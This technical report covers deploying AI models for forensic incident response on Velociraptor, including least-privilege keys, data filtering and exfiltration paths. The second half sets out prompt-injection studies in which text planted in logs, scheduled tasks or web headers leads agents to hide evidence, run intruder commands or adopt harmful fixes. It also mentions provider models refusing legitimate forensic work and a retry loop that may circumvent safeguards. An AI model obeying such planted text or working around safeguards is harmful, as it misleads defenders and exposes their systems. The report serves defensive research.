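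Pseudonyms also hide information the model needs. An intruder may register a domain that differs from the company's by one letter, and if both domains are replaced with codes, the model cannot detect the resemblance. The model also needs the real address of an outside server, or the real fingerprint of a malicious file, to compare it with known attacks.

### The suspected workstation

The company could divide the workstation's evidence as follows.

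| Treatment | Fields | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pass unchanged | Times, program names, which program started which, file fingerprints, outside addresses | The model needs exact values to build the timeline and recognise known malware |
| Replace with pseudonyms | User names, email addresses, internal computer names and addresses, user names within file paths | The model needs to link records but does not need to know who is involved |
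| Pass after filtering | Command lines, script contents | They show what the intruder did but may contain passwords |
| Keep out | Raw memory, stored passwords and keys, message texts, personnel and health files, privileged documents, customers' files | The first questions about the intrusion rarely depend on them |

If the intrusion began with a phishing email, the model may need to read that message. A responder can give the model access to only that message, not the rest of the mailbox.

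Command lines and scripts will cause most of the leaks. Suppose those in this case contain 1,000 secrets and the filter catches 99% of them. The expected number that reach the model is

1,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10

At the three rates measured for AnonLFI, the filter would miss 26, 146 or 381 secrets. If it misses each secret independently, it would have to catch about 99.995% of them to have a 95% chance of missing none. Real misses tend to cluster, because a filter that does not recognise one system's unusual key format will miss every key from that system. A single missed secret could be an administrator's password that gives access to all 2,000 endpoints. The company therefore has to assume that the model has read some secrets, and block the ways they could leak.

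### Closing the exits

Any tool that contacts an outside service can send data out, even if it is only meant to read. A web search sends the search terms to the search company. A tool that fetches a web page sends the page's address, which can contain other text. If a planted instruction gets the model to request a page from the intruder's server with a password in the address, the server receives the password before it returns anything. A password can also leak without an attacker if the model finds it in a command line and searches the web to find out what it is.

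Data can leave an AI sandbox, a closed environment in which a model's code runs, even when web traffic is blocked. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's name through the domain name system (DNS), and the lookup can carry data to whoever controls that name. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to consider DNS, telemetry and metadata as possible exits from any AI sandbox. It describes a leak that the security firm Check Point found in an OpenAI sandbox. OpenAI fixed the leak on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

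Sensitive data can also leak through the model's output. A model that has read a password may repeat it in an incident report, in a ticket that outside contractors can open, or in a query that another system logs.

The company should block all outbound connections, including DNS lookups, from the computers that run the model's tools, and then allow the few that the investigation needs. For example, ordinary software can check whether a file is known malware by sending the file's fingerprint to a reputation service. That software should accept only fingerprints that already occur in the case, because a model could encode a password to look like a fingerprint. A downloaded copy of the reputation list avoids the outside contact but will be slightly out of date.

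Software can also search outgoing reports and queries for secrets, but a search that uses the filter's own list will miss the same ten secrets the filter missed. Changing the passwords works better, since a leaked password is useless once it has been replaced. However, responders may have to delay that step to avoid alerting the intruder, and it does not protect other sensitive data, such as health records and private messages.

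If the model runs on a provider's service, the provider receives the ten secrets even when no tool can send data out. This is a strong reason for the company to run the model itself when the evidence comes from a computer with administrator credentials.

### Legal duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate, and it sets stricter conditions for health data. Sending a whole disk image to a model because filtering is inconvenient would be hard to defend under these rules. Replacing names and other identifiers with pseudonyms helps, but the data remains personal for a company that holds the key linking the pseudonyms to people.

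A provider that processes personal data for the company needs a contract that binds it to the company's documented instructions. If the provider also keeps prompts to monitor for misuse, the contract has to cover that. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms' contracts with technology providers to state where the providers store and process data. Storage and processing locations can differ. For example, OpenAI offers storage in the United Kingdom but not regional processing there. For US health organisations, OpenAI's agreement for health data does not cover live web search.

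Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and in some jurisdictions disclosure to an outsider can forfeit it. The company's lawyers should decide before an incident whether any model may read privileged documents. Customer contracts can be just as restrictive. Businesses told Anthropic that starting to use a firm that stores sensitive data requires them to notify all their customers and update contracts, which they can't do during an attack.

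Fatouros and colleagues note that financial firms have to preserve evidence and report incidents under regulatory deadlines. The company should therefore filter only what the model reads and leave the original evidence intact. US guidance is less binding. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers AI-enabled cyber defence, but it is a preliminary draft and builds on a voluntary framework.

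### When the provider's model refuses

A company can settle all of this and still find that the model refuses to read the evidence. This happened to Hugging Face, which blamed safety systems that cannot distinguish a responder from an attacker. The attacker did not face such refusals. According to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI was testing for offensive skills.

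Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that some security partners had seen earlier GPT models refuse legitimate work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a programme in which vetted defenders encounter fewer refusals, including for malware analysis. A company has to obtain approval before it needs the access. Some activities, such as credential theft and malware deployment, remain blocked even for approved users, and a safety system could still mistake evidence of these acts for an attempt to commit them.

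The company therefore needs a second model that no outside provider can switch off or restrict during an incident. SANS warns that setting one up takes weeks, and advises most organisations to rent computing capacity for it instead of buying hardware, and to connect it through software that works with any model. Renting raises the same questions about retention and contracts, so the company has to settle those in advance too.

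An open-weight fallback also needs vetting, because someone may have trained hidden behaviour into it. According to SANS, Hugging Face had not done this before relying on GLM-5.2. The company should test both the main model and the fallback on real attack logs from a closed case, with the same limits on case data and outbound connections that it would use in an emergency. Otherwise, responders may have to choose during an incident between a model that refuses to process the evidence and one that can send it anywhere.

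## Separating reading from executing

Limiting the data a model can read does not stop it from changing the computers it examines. If one of its tools accepts any command, text planted by an attacker or an ordinary mistake can turn a request to list files into a command that deletes them. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its task requires. A forensic model mostly needs to read, so its account should be able to examine evidence and execute almost nothing. The company needs several layers of control to enforce this, because each layer will fail to block some harmful actions.

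### Read-only copies

An operating system can mount a disk image read-only, presenting it as a drive but refusing every attempt to write to it. If the model asks a tool to delete or repair a file on the image, the tool gets an error. The company should also record a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the image changes, so it can later show that the copy is intact.

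An account that the model's tools cannot use must control the read-only mount. If the tools run with administrator rights, one command can remount the image with write access. File permissions have a similar weakness because a file's owner can usually change them back.

A read-only mount stops tools from altering the evidence, but an attacker can still plant content in the evidence that exploits the tools. Velociraptor's *CVE-2026-8795 YAML Injection Leading to Potential Analyst Targeting* (2026) describes a flaw in a routine that prepares collected evidence for analysis. An attacker who supplied an evidence package could hide a query in the field for the computer's name, and the query would run on the analyst's own machine with full permissions. The company should therefore analyse copies on a disposable machine that holds no keys to other systems.

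### Typed tools instead of a command shell

A command shell runs whatever text it receives, while a typed tool accepts only named arguments of fixed types. For example, a `list_processes` tool might accept one computer from the current case, a start time and an end time, which ordinary code then turns into a query. The model chooses the values but not the operation, so a planted instruction to delete files fails unless some tool can delete files.

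Careless code can let a model use an argument to run arbitrary commands, as it could with a shell. If the code pastes the model's text between quotation marks in a query, a quotation mark in that text can end the value early, and the query engine treats the rest as code. Glama's *Velociraptor MCP Server*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, describes a connector that cleans the text to prevent this. Checking each value against a list of allowed values, such as the computers in the case, is safer than trying to remove every dangerous character.

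Typed tools do not prevent harmful use of a permitted operation. The model can still search the wrong computer, read a password or start a search that overloads the network.

### Why reading a live computer is not harmless

Nobody can mount a running computer read-only, so even a query that only reads data can change evidence. The query uses memory and may overwrite traces of a program the intruder had closed. Opening a file can update its last-access time, depending on the computer's settings. If the query starts a helper program, Windows may record that program in the same places where analysts look for the intruder's programs.

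Queries to a live endpoint leave traces. An analyst can account for the traces of a few documented queries, but a model may send hundreds, which can make the timeline harder to read. The company should capture memory before the model begins and log the time of every query.

Collection also loads the machines and the network. Suppose the model requests 3 GB of files from each of the 2,000 endpoints, and they reach the forensic server over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. With eight bits to a byte, the transfer takes

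2,000 × 3 × 8 = 48,000 seconds

or more than 13 hours. According to Velociraptor's *Artifact Security*, running one popular bulk file collection across many computers is "almost always a bad idea". The software on each endpoint enforces the limits on how much a collection may return, so an intruder who controls that software can ignore them. The server has no hard storage limit of its own.

A query can also warn an intruder who controls the endpoint, because it arrives in readable form and shows which file name or address the responders are looking for. Velociraptor's developers suggest searching the endpoint for a broader pattern and filtering the results on the server. A typed tool can do this every time, which isn't guaranteed when a model writes its own searches.

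Some reads are almost as powerful as execution. The memory of the Windows process that handles logins can contain usable credentials, and so can a copy of the database that stores a network's accounts. Anyone who obtains these credentials may be able to log in and take over computers without using the forensic server again.

### One language for queries and commands

Velociraptor's query language, VQL, resembles the database language SQL. The query `SELECT * FROM pslist()` lists running processes, while a query that begins `SELECT * FROM execve(` runs a program. A filter that accepted every query beginning with SELECT, on the assumption that SELECT only reads, would accept both. Velociraptor's *Server Automation* explains that VQL also contains administrative functions, including one that starts new collections on endpoints.

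Most users work with artifacts, which are saved queries with a name and a few parameters. Running an artifact on an endpoint is a collection, and running it on many endpoints is a hunt. Velociraptor's endpoint software typically has the highest privileges on the computer, so the choice of artifact matters a great deal:

- `Windows.System.CmdShell` runs any command the user types.
- `Generic.Client.VQL` runs any query the user supplies, including one that starts a program.
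- `Windows.Sysinternals.Autoruns` also starts a program, but it restricts what the user can pass to it.

The Velociraptor server restricts who may launch each artifact. A reader can view collected results, and an analyst can also run further queries on them. An investigator can also collect from endpoints and start hunts. An artifact writer can create new artifacts, and an administrator controls the server. A separate API role lets software send queries to the server.

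Each role is a bundle of permissions. One of these, EXECVE, lets a user run arbitrary commands, and organisations usually reserve it for administrators. Both `CmdShell` and `Generic.Client.VQL` require it. In a demonstration by Velociraptor (2020), an investigator called Alice tries to collect `CmdShell`, but the server does not schedule the collection because she lacks EXECVE. She could still collect `Autoruns`, which does not require it.

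An administrator's key would pass the same check, but it would also allow its holder to write new artifacts, reconfigure the server and change other users' permissions. Velociraptor's developers describe an API key with administrator rights as "effectively root on your entire server".

Set-up guides often recommend an administrator key. Velociraptor's API guide gives its example key the administrator role. One connector in Glama's directory is also meant to use an administrator key, even though it relies on standard artifacts and avoids arbitrary scripts. Glama's *Megaraptor MCP* describes a connector whose instructions instead assign the key a reader, investigator or administrator role depending on the work it has to do.

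### Why an investigator key is still too broad

An investigator key blocks the obvious route to a command shell, but it is still a poor choice for a model. Velociraptor applies permissions to a whole organisation (its term for a separate group of endpoints, users and data on the server), not to individual computers. If all 2,000 endpoints belong to one organisation, the key can collect from all of them and read every earlier result, including those from closed cases. Any limits on access to case data must then come from other software.

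The server also checks permissions only when someone launches a collection. The software on the endpoint does not distinguish between users, so a query can do anything once it arrives. A user with the investigator role can collect the login credentials described above. Velociraptor's developers call the role's restrictions a best effort to avoid accidents and advise against giving the role to anyone untrusted. A model that reads text written by an intruder should count as untrusted.

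They offer a narrower option, in which an administrator marks chosen artifacts as "basic" and gives an account permission to launch only those. In their example, a new artifact runs `ipconfig`, a Windows command that displays network settings, and accepts no parameters. A low-privilege user can launch it but cannot change the command. The forensic server enforces this typed tool, so the restriction holds even if someone steals the key and bypasses the MCP server.

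The company could therefore give the model's MCP server the API role, the reader role and permission to launch basic artifacts. It has to choose carefully which artifacts to mark as basic, because the permission covers every basic artifact in the organisation and the server skips their other permission requirements.

A basic endpoint artifact can run on any of the 2,000 endpoints. To confine the model to the suspect workstation, a responder could write server artifacts that each start one fixed collection on that computer. Velociraptor can run such an artifact with the responder's permissions even though the model's own account lacks them. Each artifact must fix both the target and the operation, or the model could use the responder's permissions for something else.

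The reader role can still access old results. Velociraptor's *Security Advisories fixed in release 0.77.3* mentions that teams can isolate cases in separate organisations on one server. Without that separation, the MCP server has to filter the results, and anyone with a stolen key could bypass the filter.

### When the server's check fails

Researchers have repeatedly found ways past the permission checks. Velociraptor (2025) disclosed that an artifact for changing the endpoint software's configuration required no extra permission, so an investigator could use it to run commands and take over endpoints.

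Velociraptor's *CVE-2026-19583* (2026) describes a flaw with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. The server checked for the EXECVE permission when a user launched a collection, but not when the user scheduled the same artifact as continuous monitoring. An investigator could therefore run restricted command-shell artifacts by scheduling them. Velociraptor's *CVE-2026-64952* (2026) describes another flaw, which put evidence at risk by letting investigators delete hunts without the required permission, one that usually only administrators hold.

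Velociraptor's *Security Advisories* lists 31 flaws with 2026 identifiers and eight from the previous three years. Some involve crashes or web pages, not permissions. The increase probably reflects closer scrutiny more than worse code, since several outside researchers reviewed the software in 2026. Velociraptor's developers say it began as a tool for small, trusted teams and later gained controls on individual users.

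Narrow keys reduce the damage from such flaws. All three attacks above required general permission to collect from endpoints, which a key limited to basic artifacts lacks. Velociraptor's *CVE-2026-64954* (2026) describes a fourth flaw that is more worrying for this design, because it let a user who could run arbitrary queries (usually an analyst) switch off the permission check and start new collections. An API key also allows queries, so the MCP server should never pass on a query the model has written.

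The company also has to install updates quickly. Velociraptor 0.77.2 fixed the three flaws from 2026, and version 0.77.3, announced on 5 October, contains further permission fixes.

Between incidents, the company can use Velociraptor's lockdown mode, which denies powerful permissions even to administrators and prevents new collections. Lifting the lockdown requires editing a file on the server and restarting the server, so a stolen administrator account is usually not enough to lift it. But responders have to lift it when they need new collections, which is also when the model is most likely to read hostile text.

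### Separate keys and a separate executor

Some program still needs the power to isolate a computer. The company should give that power to a separate service, with a different key from the one the model uses to read data. An attacker who takes over the model's reading tools with planted text then cannot isolate anything directly. Swimlane's *Velociraptor Dfir* instead describes one connector that offers both custom queries and quarantine through a single administrator key.

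Two keys provide little protection if both are on the same machine. Velociraptor stores an API key in a plain text file, so a model with a tool for reading local files could read the second key. The service that executes actions therefore needs its own machine, or at least an account whose files the model's tools cannot open.

In the running example, an isolation that needs approval would work as follows:

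1. The model calls a tool named `request_isolation` with the workstation's identifier and a reason. The tool can only add a request to a queue.
2. A responder reviews the request in an application that the model cannot reach, and approves it.
3. The executing service, an ordinary program with no model inside it, confirms the approval and checks how many computers are already isolated.
4. The service sends the isolation command to the forensic server with its own key and records the result.

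The request should identify an endpoint by the ID that Velociraptor derives from the endpoint's cryptographic key. A compromised endpoint can report a false computer name, so a request that used names could isolate the wrong machine.

This arrangement stops the model from acting without permission, but it does not stop a responder from approving a harmful request. An intruder who takes over the executing service also gains its key, so the service should accept only a few types of request and never interpret evidence text. If the company suspects a key has been stolen, it should remove the key's permissions through Velociraptor's user management screen, where changes apply immediately. Velociraptor's documentation is inconsistent about whether the same change made from the command line needs a restart.

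Role names don't reliably show what a key can do. Palo Alto Networks' *Investigator* describes a role of the same name in the security product Cortex XDR that can run queries but cannot isolate endpoints or run scripts. In Velociraptor, an investigator can launch any endpoint artifact if they hold the permissions it lists. The company should therefore try to quarantine a test computer with the reading key and confirm that the server refuses.

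### Protocol SIFT and Valhuntir

Two forensic systems built around the SIFT Workstation, SANS's standard set of forensic tools, divide control between instructions and code differently. *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, by Rob T. Lee of SANS (writing as robtlee73), describes the first version of Protocol SIFT, the framework behind the Find Evil! contest. This version runs Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, in the workstation's terminal.

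An analyst might ask the agent to find hidden processes in a memory image. It lists the processes with two different tools, notices one that appears in only one list, checks that process's network connections and extracts it for study. Lee writes that this cuts the work from 90 minutes to 12. He tested the system with more than 40 students, and about two-thirds reached findings meaningfully faster.

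Instruction files specify which forensic procedures the agent should follow. The central rule is that established tools must produce the evidence. The model may interpret their output but may not summarise raw data. The system logs the prompts, commands and outputs, which helps an analyst trace errors. But an instruction file cannot prevent a coding agent from running other commands in the same terminal.

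Protocol SIFT also has a loop that makes the agent try again when a tool fails, until it succeeds or reports what is blocking it. This is useful when the agent has chosen the wrong settings for a memory image. It is riskier when a safeguard has refused the action, because the agent may look for a way around the safeguard. The company should set up the system so that a refusal ends the attempt and alerts a responder.

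The subtitle of Lee's article promised "court-admissible evidence". But in a SANS statement, Lee describes Protocol SIFT as an experiment that nobody has validated for forensic soundness, and says it is not admissible in court. A trained responder must validate its findings.

Valhuntir's *Architecture* describes a system that enforces more of its rules in code. The model reaches forensic tools through a gateway and several MCP servers. A server rejects a finding submitted by the model if the source file is missing from the evidence register or if nothing records how the model obtained the result. The model's own report of the commands it ran counts as a record, but with a lower trust rating.

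An accepted finding remains a draft until a human examiner approves it with a password. The model does not have the password, so it cannot approve its own work. Each approval also creates a cryptographic signature, which the report software checks to detect later changes. In Protocol SIFT's first version, the analyst's review was a procedure people had to remember to follow.

The password protects Valhuntir's findings, but the model can run commands without it. On Linux, the model has a general command tool with a denylist of about ten forbidden programs. Any other program can run, including some, such as scripting languages, that might do the same damage as the forbidden ones. The Windows server is stricter and rejects everything except the 31 catalogued tools on its allowlist.

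Some of Valhuntir's other protections, including a sandbox that blocks writing to protected files, work only when the model runs in Claude Code. A company that switched to a fallback model in a different application during an incident would lose them. In the simplest installation, the model's application, the tools and the case files share one machine, so a harmful command could reach all of them.

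Valhuntir is the better starting point for a company that must defend its conclusions, because code checks where each finding came from and a person has to approve it. For containment, the company would still need a separate executing service. On Linux, it should also replace the general command tool with an allowlist.

### Permissions for the suspected workstation

The table applies these layers to the running example. "Allowed" means the model's request runs immediately, within the stated limit. "Gated" means the request waits for a responder's approval. "Absent" means the model has no tool for the operation and its key has no permission for it.

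| Operation | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Search the filtered evidence from the workstation's forensic copy | Allowed | Read-only mount on a machine that holds no keys |
| List programs and connections on the live workstation | Allowed | Server artifact with a fixed target |
| Check all 2,000 endpoints for one program and return only computer names | Allowed, three times per case | Fixed hunt and a running count |
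| Collect logs from another computer | Gated | Case record, which only a responder can extend |
| Capture the workstation's memory | Gated | Executing service, which sends the capture to the evidence store and not to the model |
| Isolate one workstation | Allowed, once per incident | Executing service and a running count |
| Isolate a further workstation or any server | Gated | Executing service |
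| Disable an account or reset its password | Gated | Executing service |
| Restore a computer | Gated | Executing service, after it checks the record of collected evidence |
| Run a command or query that the model has written | Absent | Typed tools only, and a key without EXECVE |
| Write artifacts, change permissions or delete results | Absent | A key without these permissions |

Evidence in memory disappears quickly, but the gate on memory capture need not delay the first capture. An ordinary program can start that capture without the model as soon as a serious alert arrives, and the gate then applies only to further captures that the model requests.

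Leaving out the command tool will sometimes slow an investigation, because no set of typed tools covers every case. In a case they don't cover, a responder can run the command from their own account and add the result to the case record. If the same need keeps coming up, the company can write a new typed tool for it after the incident.

### Mistakes to look for in a review

A reviewer can find a shared key by listing the accounts on the forensic server and comparing them with its audit log. If queries and isolations appear under the same account name, the same key is being used for both. The set-up notes may also still contain the command that created the key, including the word "administrator". The most direct test is to use the model's key to request `CmdShell` on a test computer. The server should refuse the request and name the missing permission.

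A reviewer can find tools that are too broad by reading the tool list that the MCP server sends to the model. A tool called `run_command`, or one whose only argument is a block of free text, is in effect a shell. The reviewer should also read the code behind the narrower tools, because a tool with a harmless name may pass its arguments to a shell.

Arbitrary queries are easier to miss because "query" sounds like reading. Swimlane lists "Search with Custom Query" directly after ordinary searches for file names and hashes, but a custom VQL query can start a program if the key allows it. The reviewer should ask who writes the final query text, and accept only fixed queries into which code inserts checked values.

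The last mistake is to enforce a rule only in the software between the model and the forensic server. One connector in Glama's directory has a setting that disables chosen tools. This helps only while every request passes through the connector, because the key behind it keeps all its permissions. Hiding an artifact from Velociraptor's menus is even weaker, because a user with permission to collect it can still launch it through the API. To test for this, the reviewer should connect directly to the forensic server with the model's key and attempt each operation that the table lists as gated or absent. If an attempt succeeds, the server is not enforcing that rule.

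## Treating telemetry as evidence an attacker may have written

Narrow permissions limit what the model can do to the company's computers, but they do not ensure that the evidence it reads is true. An intruder who cannot get a command past the forensic server may still convince the model that the workstation is clean. If the team then closes the case, the intruder stays in the network without having broken any permission rule.

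### Fields an intruder can write

Security logs record what attackers do, so they also record text that attackers choose. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel an adversary can write to.

An attacker can often write text into a company's logs without having access to any of its computers. A web server logs the address a visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser gives for itself, and the visitor can set both to any text. A login page logs the user name that someone tried. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) treat these fields as attacker-controlled, along with the body of a web request, the domain name in a DNS lookup and the raw log message. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) points out that error messages typically repeat the input that caused the error, so any ordinary user can get text into an error log.

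An intruder on the workstation can write much more, including file contents and the commands that Windows runs on a schedule. The table shows how much control an attacker needs to write to each field.

| Field | Who can choose or falsify it |
|---|---|
| Requested web address, browser name, attempted user name | Anyone who can reach the company's website or login page |
| Header in a web server's reply | Whoever runs that server |
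| File name, file contents, name and command of a scheduled task | Anyone with a suitable account on the workstation |
| List of running programs from the workstation's sensor | An intruder with full control of the workstation |
| Time and addresses of a connection in the firewall's log | An intruder who controls the firewall, although any intruder can choose which computers to connect from |

The analyst may not see the text that the model reads. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, call this a "perception gap". White text on a white page is invisible to someone who opens the document, but a tool that extracts the text passes it to the model. An analyst can also read words in a picture that a text-only model can't. Opening the document therefore doesn't show the analyst what the model received, so the company should keep the extracted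 text and let the analyst view it beside the original.

### False evidence and planted instructions

An intruder can use these fields to plant false evidence or to plant instructions for the model. False evidence, such as a changed file timestamp or an invented chat log that blames a colleague, would mislead anyone who took it at face value, and this problem is much older than language models. A planted instruction might tell the model to leave a file out of its report. An analyst would probably recognise such text as a sign of an attack, but a model might obey it.

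An analyst would read "this file has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an instruction. Breitinger and colleagues note that a defender cannot tell from the text alone which of the two a model will do.

Some defences against injected instructions do not work against false data. A filter that searches for instructions will not catch a false timestamp, because a timestamp contains no instructions. Telling the model to treat evidence as data does not help either, because the model is supposed to draw conclusions from data. False claims do not always succeed, though. Breitinger and colleagues cite a study in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

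The researchers' own demonstration used a disk image containing two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note made to look like a picture classifier's output. The note labelled the animals as triceratopses and included an instruction to discard the earlier label. A small model running on the analyst's computer, with read-only access to the case, then reported that the disk held no pictures classified as rhinos. Its tools returned every file as text, so it could not view the photographs. When the researchers added a tool for viewing pictures, one of the two models they tried rejected the note.

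These were single runs with small models, and the attacks succeeded less often against larger models. But the model needed only read access to reach the wrong answer. In another run, a planted note contained an instruction to contact an outside address. The model identified the note as a possible attack but contacted the address anyway.

### Sensors that report falsely

An intruder with full control of the workstation also controls the programs that monitor it, and can stop the sensor, hide a program from it or send invented records in its name. Falsified records need not contain any strange text, because a list of running programs with one entry missing looks like any other list. Velociraptor's software on the endpoint has the same weakness, so querying the workstation through a second tool does not provide independent confirmation.

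*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) cites earlier research on automated network defence in which an attacker who had partly compromised a system could change or create logs and alerts at will. Cleaning the text in those logs would not have helped.

The company should treat a lack of recorded activity on a suspect computer as weak evidence that nothing happened. If the computer's sensor reports no outgoing connections between 2 and 3 a.m., but the firewall recorded 40 from the same computer, the contradiction is a strong sign of compromise. Records that left the computer before the intruder gained full control are more reliable than later ones, as long as the intruder cannot change them in the central store.

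A forensic copy can be false for the same reason if the capture software runs on the compromised system. Removing the disk and copying it on another machine avoids this, but shutting the computer down to do so loses the contents of memory. If the system is a virtual machine, the host computer can capture both disk and memory from outside it.

### Hiding evidence from an agent on Velociraptor

Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, presented at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, tested a set-up very close to the running example, in which an agent used MCP and Velociraptor to investigate a compromised Windows computer. The intruder had created a scheduled task, which makes Windows start a program at set times, and had put text for the model in the task's command. The text was formatted so that part of it appeared to be outside the record that contained it. When the agent requested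 the list of tasks, the results included this text.

Attackers have tried similar methods outside the laboratory. Nakajima cites a malware sample that Check Point reported in 2025, which contained instructions for AI systems to say they had found no malware.

In one demonstration, text planted by an intruder led the agent to report that a compromised computer was free of threats. With different planted text, the agent reported a legitimate Microsoft update task as suspicious and made up reasons. In another demonstration, it ran the intruder's commands on the Windows computer and on a connected Linux machine. The intruder could also plant text outside the computer, in one case in a header sent by a web server, which the agent read while researching a suspicious connection.

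The agent in these demonstrations had administrator access. Nakajima found that Velociraptor's investigator role blocks the artifacts needed to run commands, but does not prevent the agent from hiding evidence or reporting a harmless task as malicious. Both require only the ability to read data and write an answer, so narrower permissions would not prevent them either.

Nakajima then measured how often the agent hid the evidence, using four models and four wordings of the analyst's request, with 50 trials of each combination.

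| Wording of the request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured form | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

All of these models are now old, but the spread within each column still shows how much wording can matter. The attack on Qwen3-235B went from never working to always working when the analyst's wording changed. Casual language alone does not explain the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted every attack under the most casual wording. A company that lets analysts phrase their own questions cannot predict its exposure by testing only one wording.

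The structured request required an answer in fixed fields, including reasons and notable tasks. Nakajima attributes its success to the fixed format and objective. But the request also included an instruction to look for odd file paths, and its sample answer already marked the tasks as suspicious. A model that copied the sample would have counted as resisting the attack. Nakajima reports no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the format. The attack succeeded in none of 50 trials, but its true success rate could still be several per cent.

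### Labels, summaries and restricted output

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which only read logs and had no tools. They combined four kinds of attack, four levels of defence and three tasks (labelling each log entry, summarising it or recommending a response) into 48 conditions, each with 120 synthetic malicious entries.

Without defences, the attacks succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average. Marking each field as untrusted data reduced this to 17.3%, and adding a keyword filter reduced it to 13.2%. Marking the fields and restricting output to a few fixed labels or prewritten sentences reduced it to 11.8%.

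These averages include attacks that hardly ever worked, such as plain commands to ignore previous instructions. An intruder would prefer the attacks that worked, which falsely claimed authority or imitated the log's structure. The next table gives the highest success rate among the four attacks in each condition.

| Task | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and keyword filter | Marked fields and restricted output |
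|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

The mean of the last column is 30%, not 11.8%. Summarization was the most vulnerable task because it requires choosing what to include. In the worst case, 96% of the summaries omitted or played down the attack, but none explicitly called the entry benign, so software that searched for the word "benign" would have missed them all.

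Restricted output nearly removed the attack in Nakajima's study but only partly helped here. Against false claims of authority in the labelling task, it did worse (33%) than marked fields alone (15%), a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty of roughly seven to nine points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model had already accepted the false claim before it chose a label, so limiting its choices could not undo the mistake.

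Nakajima's restriction instructed the model to give reasons and name suspicious tasks, while Pandey and Bhujang's forced the model's answer into a fixed format afterwards. Asking for reasons may make a model examine the evidence more carefully, but neither study isolated that effect. A fixed format is still useful because other software can check the answer and it leaves no room for stray commands, but the company should not rely on it to prevent a manipulated verdict.

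### Plausible repairs

An attack can also work without looking like a command to the model. Pasquini and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Their attacker had no account on the target and knew nothing about its internal workings, but sent faulty requests to a public website so that the error logs recorded a false explanation of the errors and a harmful "fix". One fix was to install software from a source the attacker controlled, and another was to return to an old version with known flaws.

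The researchers tested two agents, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), three applications and three harmful fixes, with five runs of each combination. In 90% of the 180 runs, the agent adopted the attacker's fix. The agents sometimes added correct details about the system to the false diagnosis, which would make it more convincing to a human reviewer. When the researchers replaced the false explanations with ten standard prompt injections, none succeeded, and the agent often identified the text as malicious.

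Prompt-injection detectors missed most of the false explanations. Products from Microsoft and Meta caught none, and a third detector caught 15%. Shah found a similar weakness when testing commands planted in cloud logs. Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same text outside a log.

Shah also measured what eight models did with such logs when they were free to investigate and repair. The models executed the planted command in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Instructing them not to execute fixes cut the rate to zero or close to it for most models, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of cases. Noticing an attack was not enough to prevent harm. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the planted text in 128 of 160 runs, yet it ran some dangerous command in 25.

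Pasquini and colleagues' defence removes the attacker's text before the model can read it. During set-up, software sends a unique marker to every input of the application and searches the logs for it. An outsider can write wherever the marker appears, so the software creates a template for each kind of entry that contains it. In operation, the software replaces the outsider's text with a consistent pseudonym such as "User#12". Human analysts can still read the original logs.

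With this defence in place, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agents solved 17 of 36 ordinary fault-finding runs, compared with 18 without it. The defence can miss an input that the set-up never tried, and it does not stop attackers who can influence the agent in other ways.

The method's good result depends on the kind of problem being investigated. A misconfigured port has little to do with what visitors typed, so deleting their text removes almost no useful information. In an intrusion, the attacker's text is often the evidence. An analyst who sees "Command#12" in place of a scheduled task's command cannot tell whether it starts an updater or steals passwords. The method therefore suits the company's web and login logs better than the contents of the workstation.

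### Newer models and stronger attackers

Recent models are much harder to fool with planted instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, an outside firm. During the test, a model-based check reviewed each action, and other software scanned tool results for planted instructions. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

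The models' own resistance probably explains most of this result, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without these safeguards. A check's effect is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's equivalent check.

Anthropic commissioned the test but did not see the scenarios beforehand. The attacks were optimised against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not adapted to the models under test. An attack counted as successful only if it led to a harmful action, such as leaking data or committing fraud, so a false report that a computer was clean would not have counted. The tasks involved browsers and other tools, not forensic logs.

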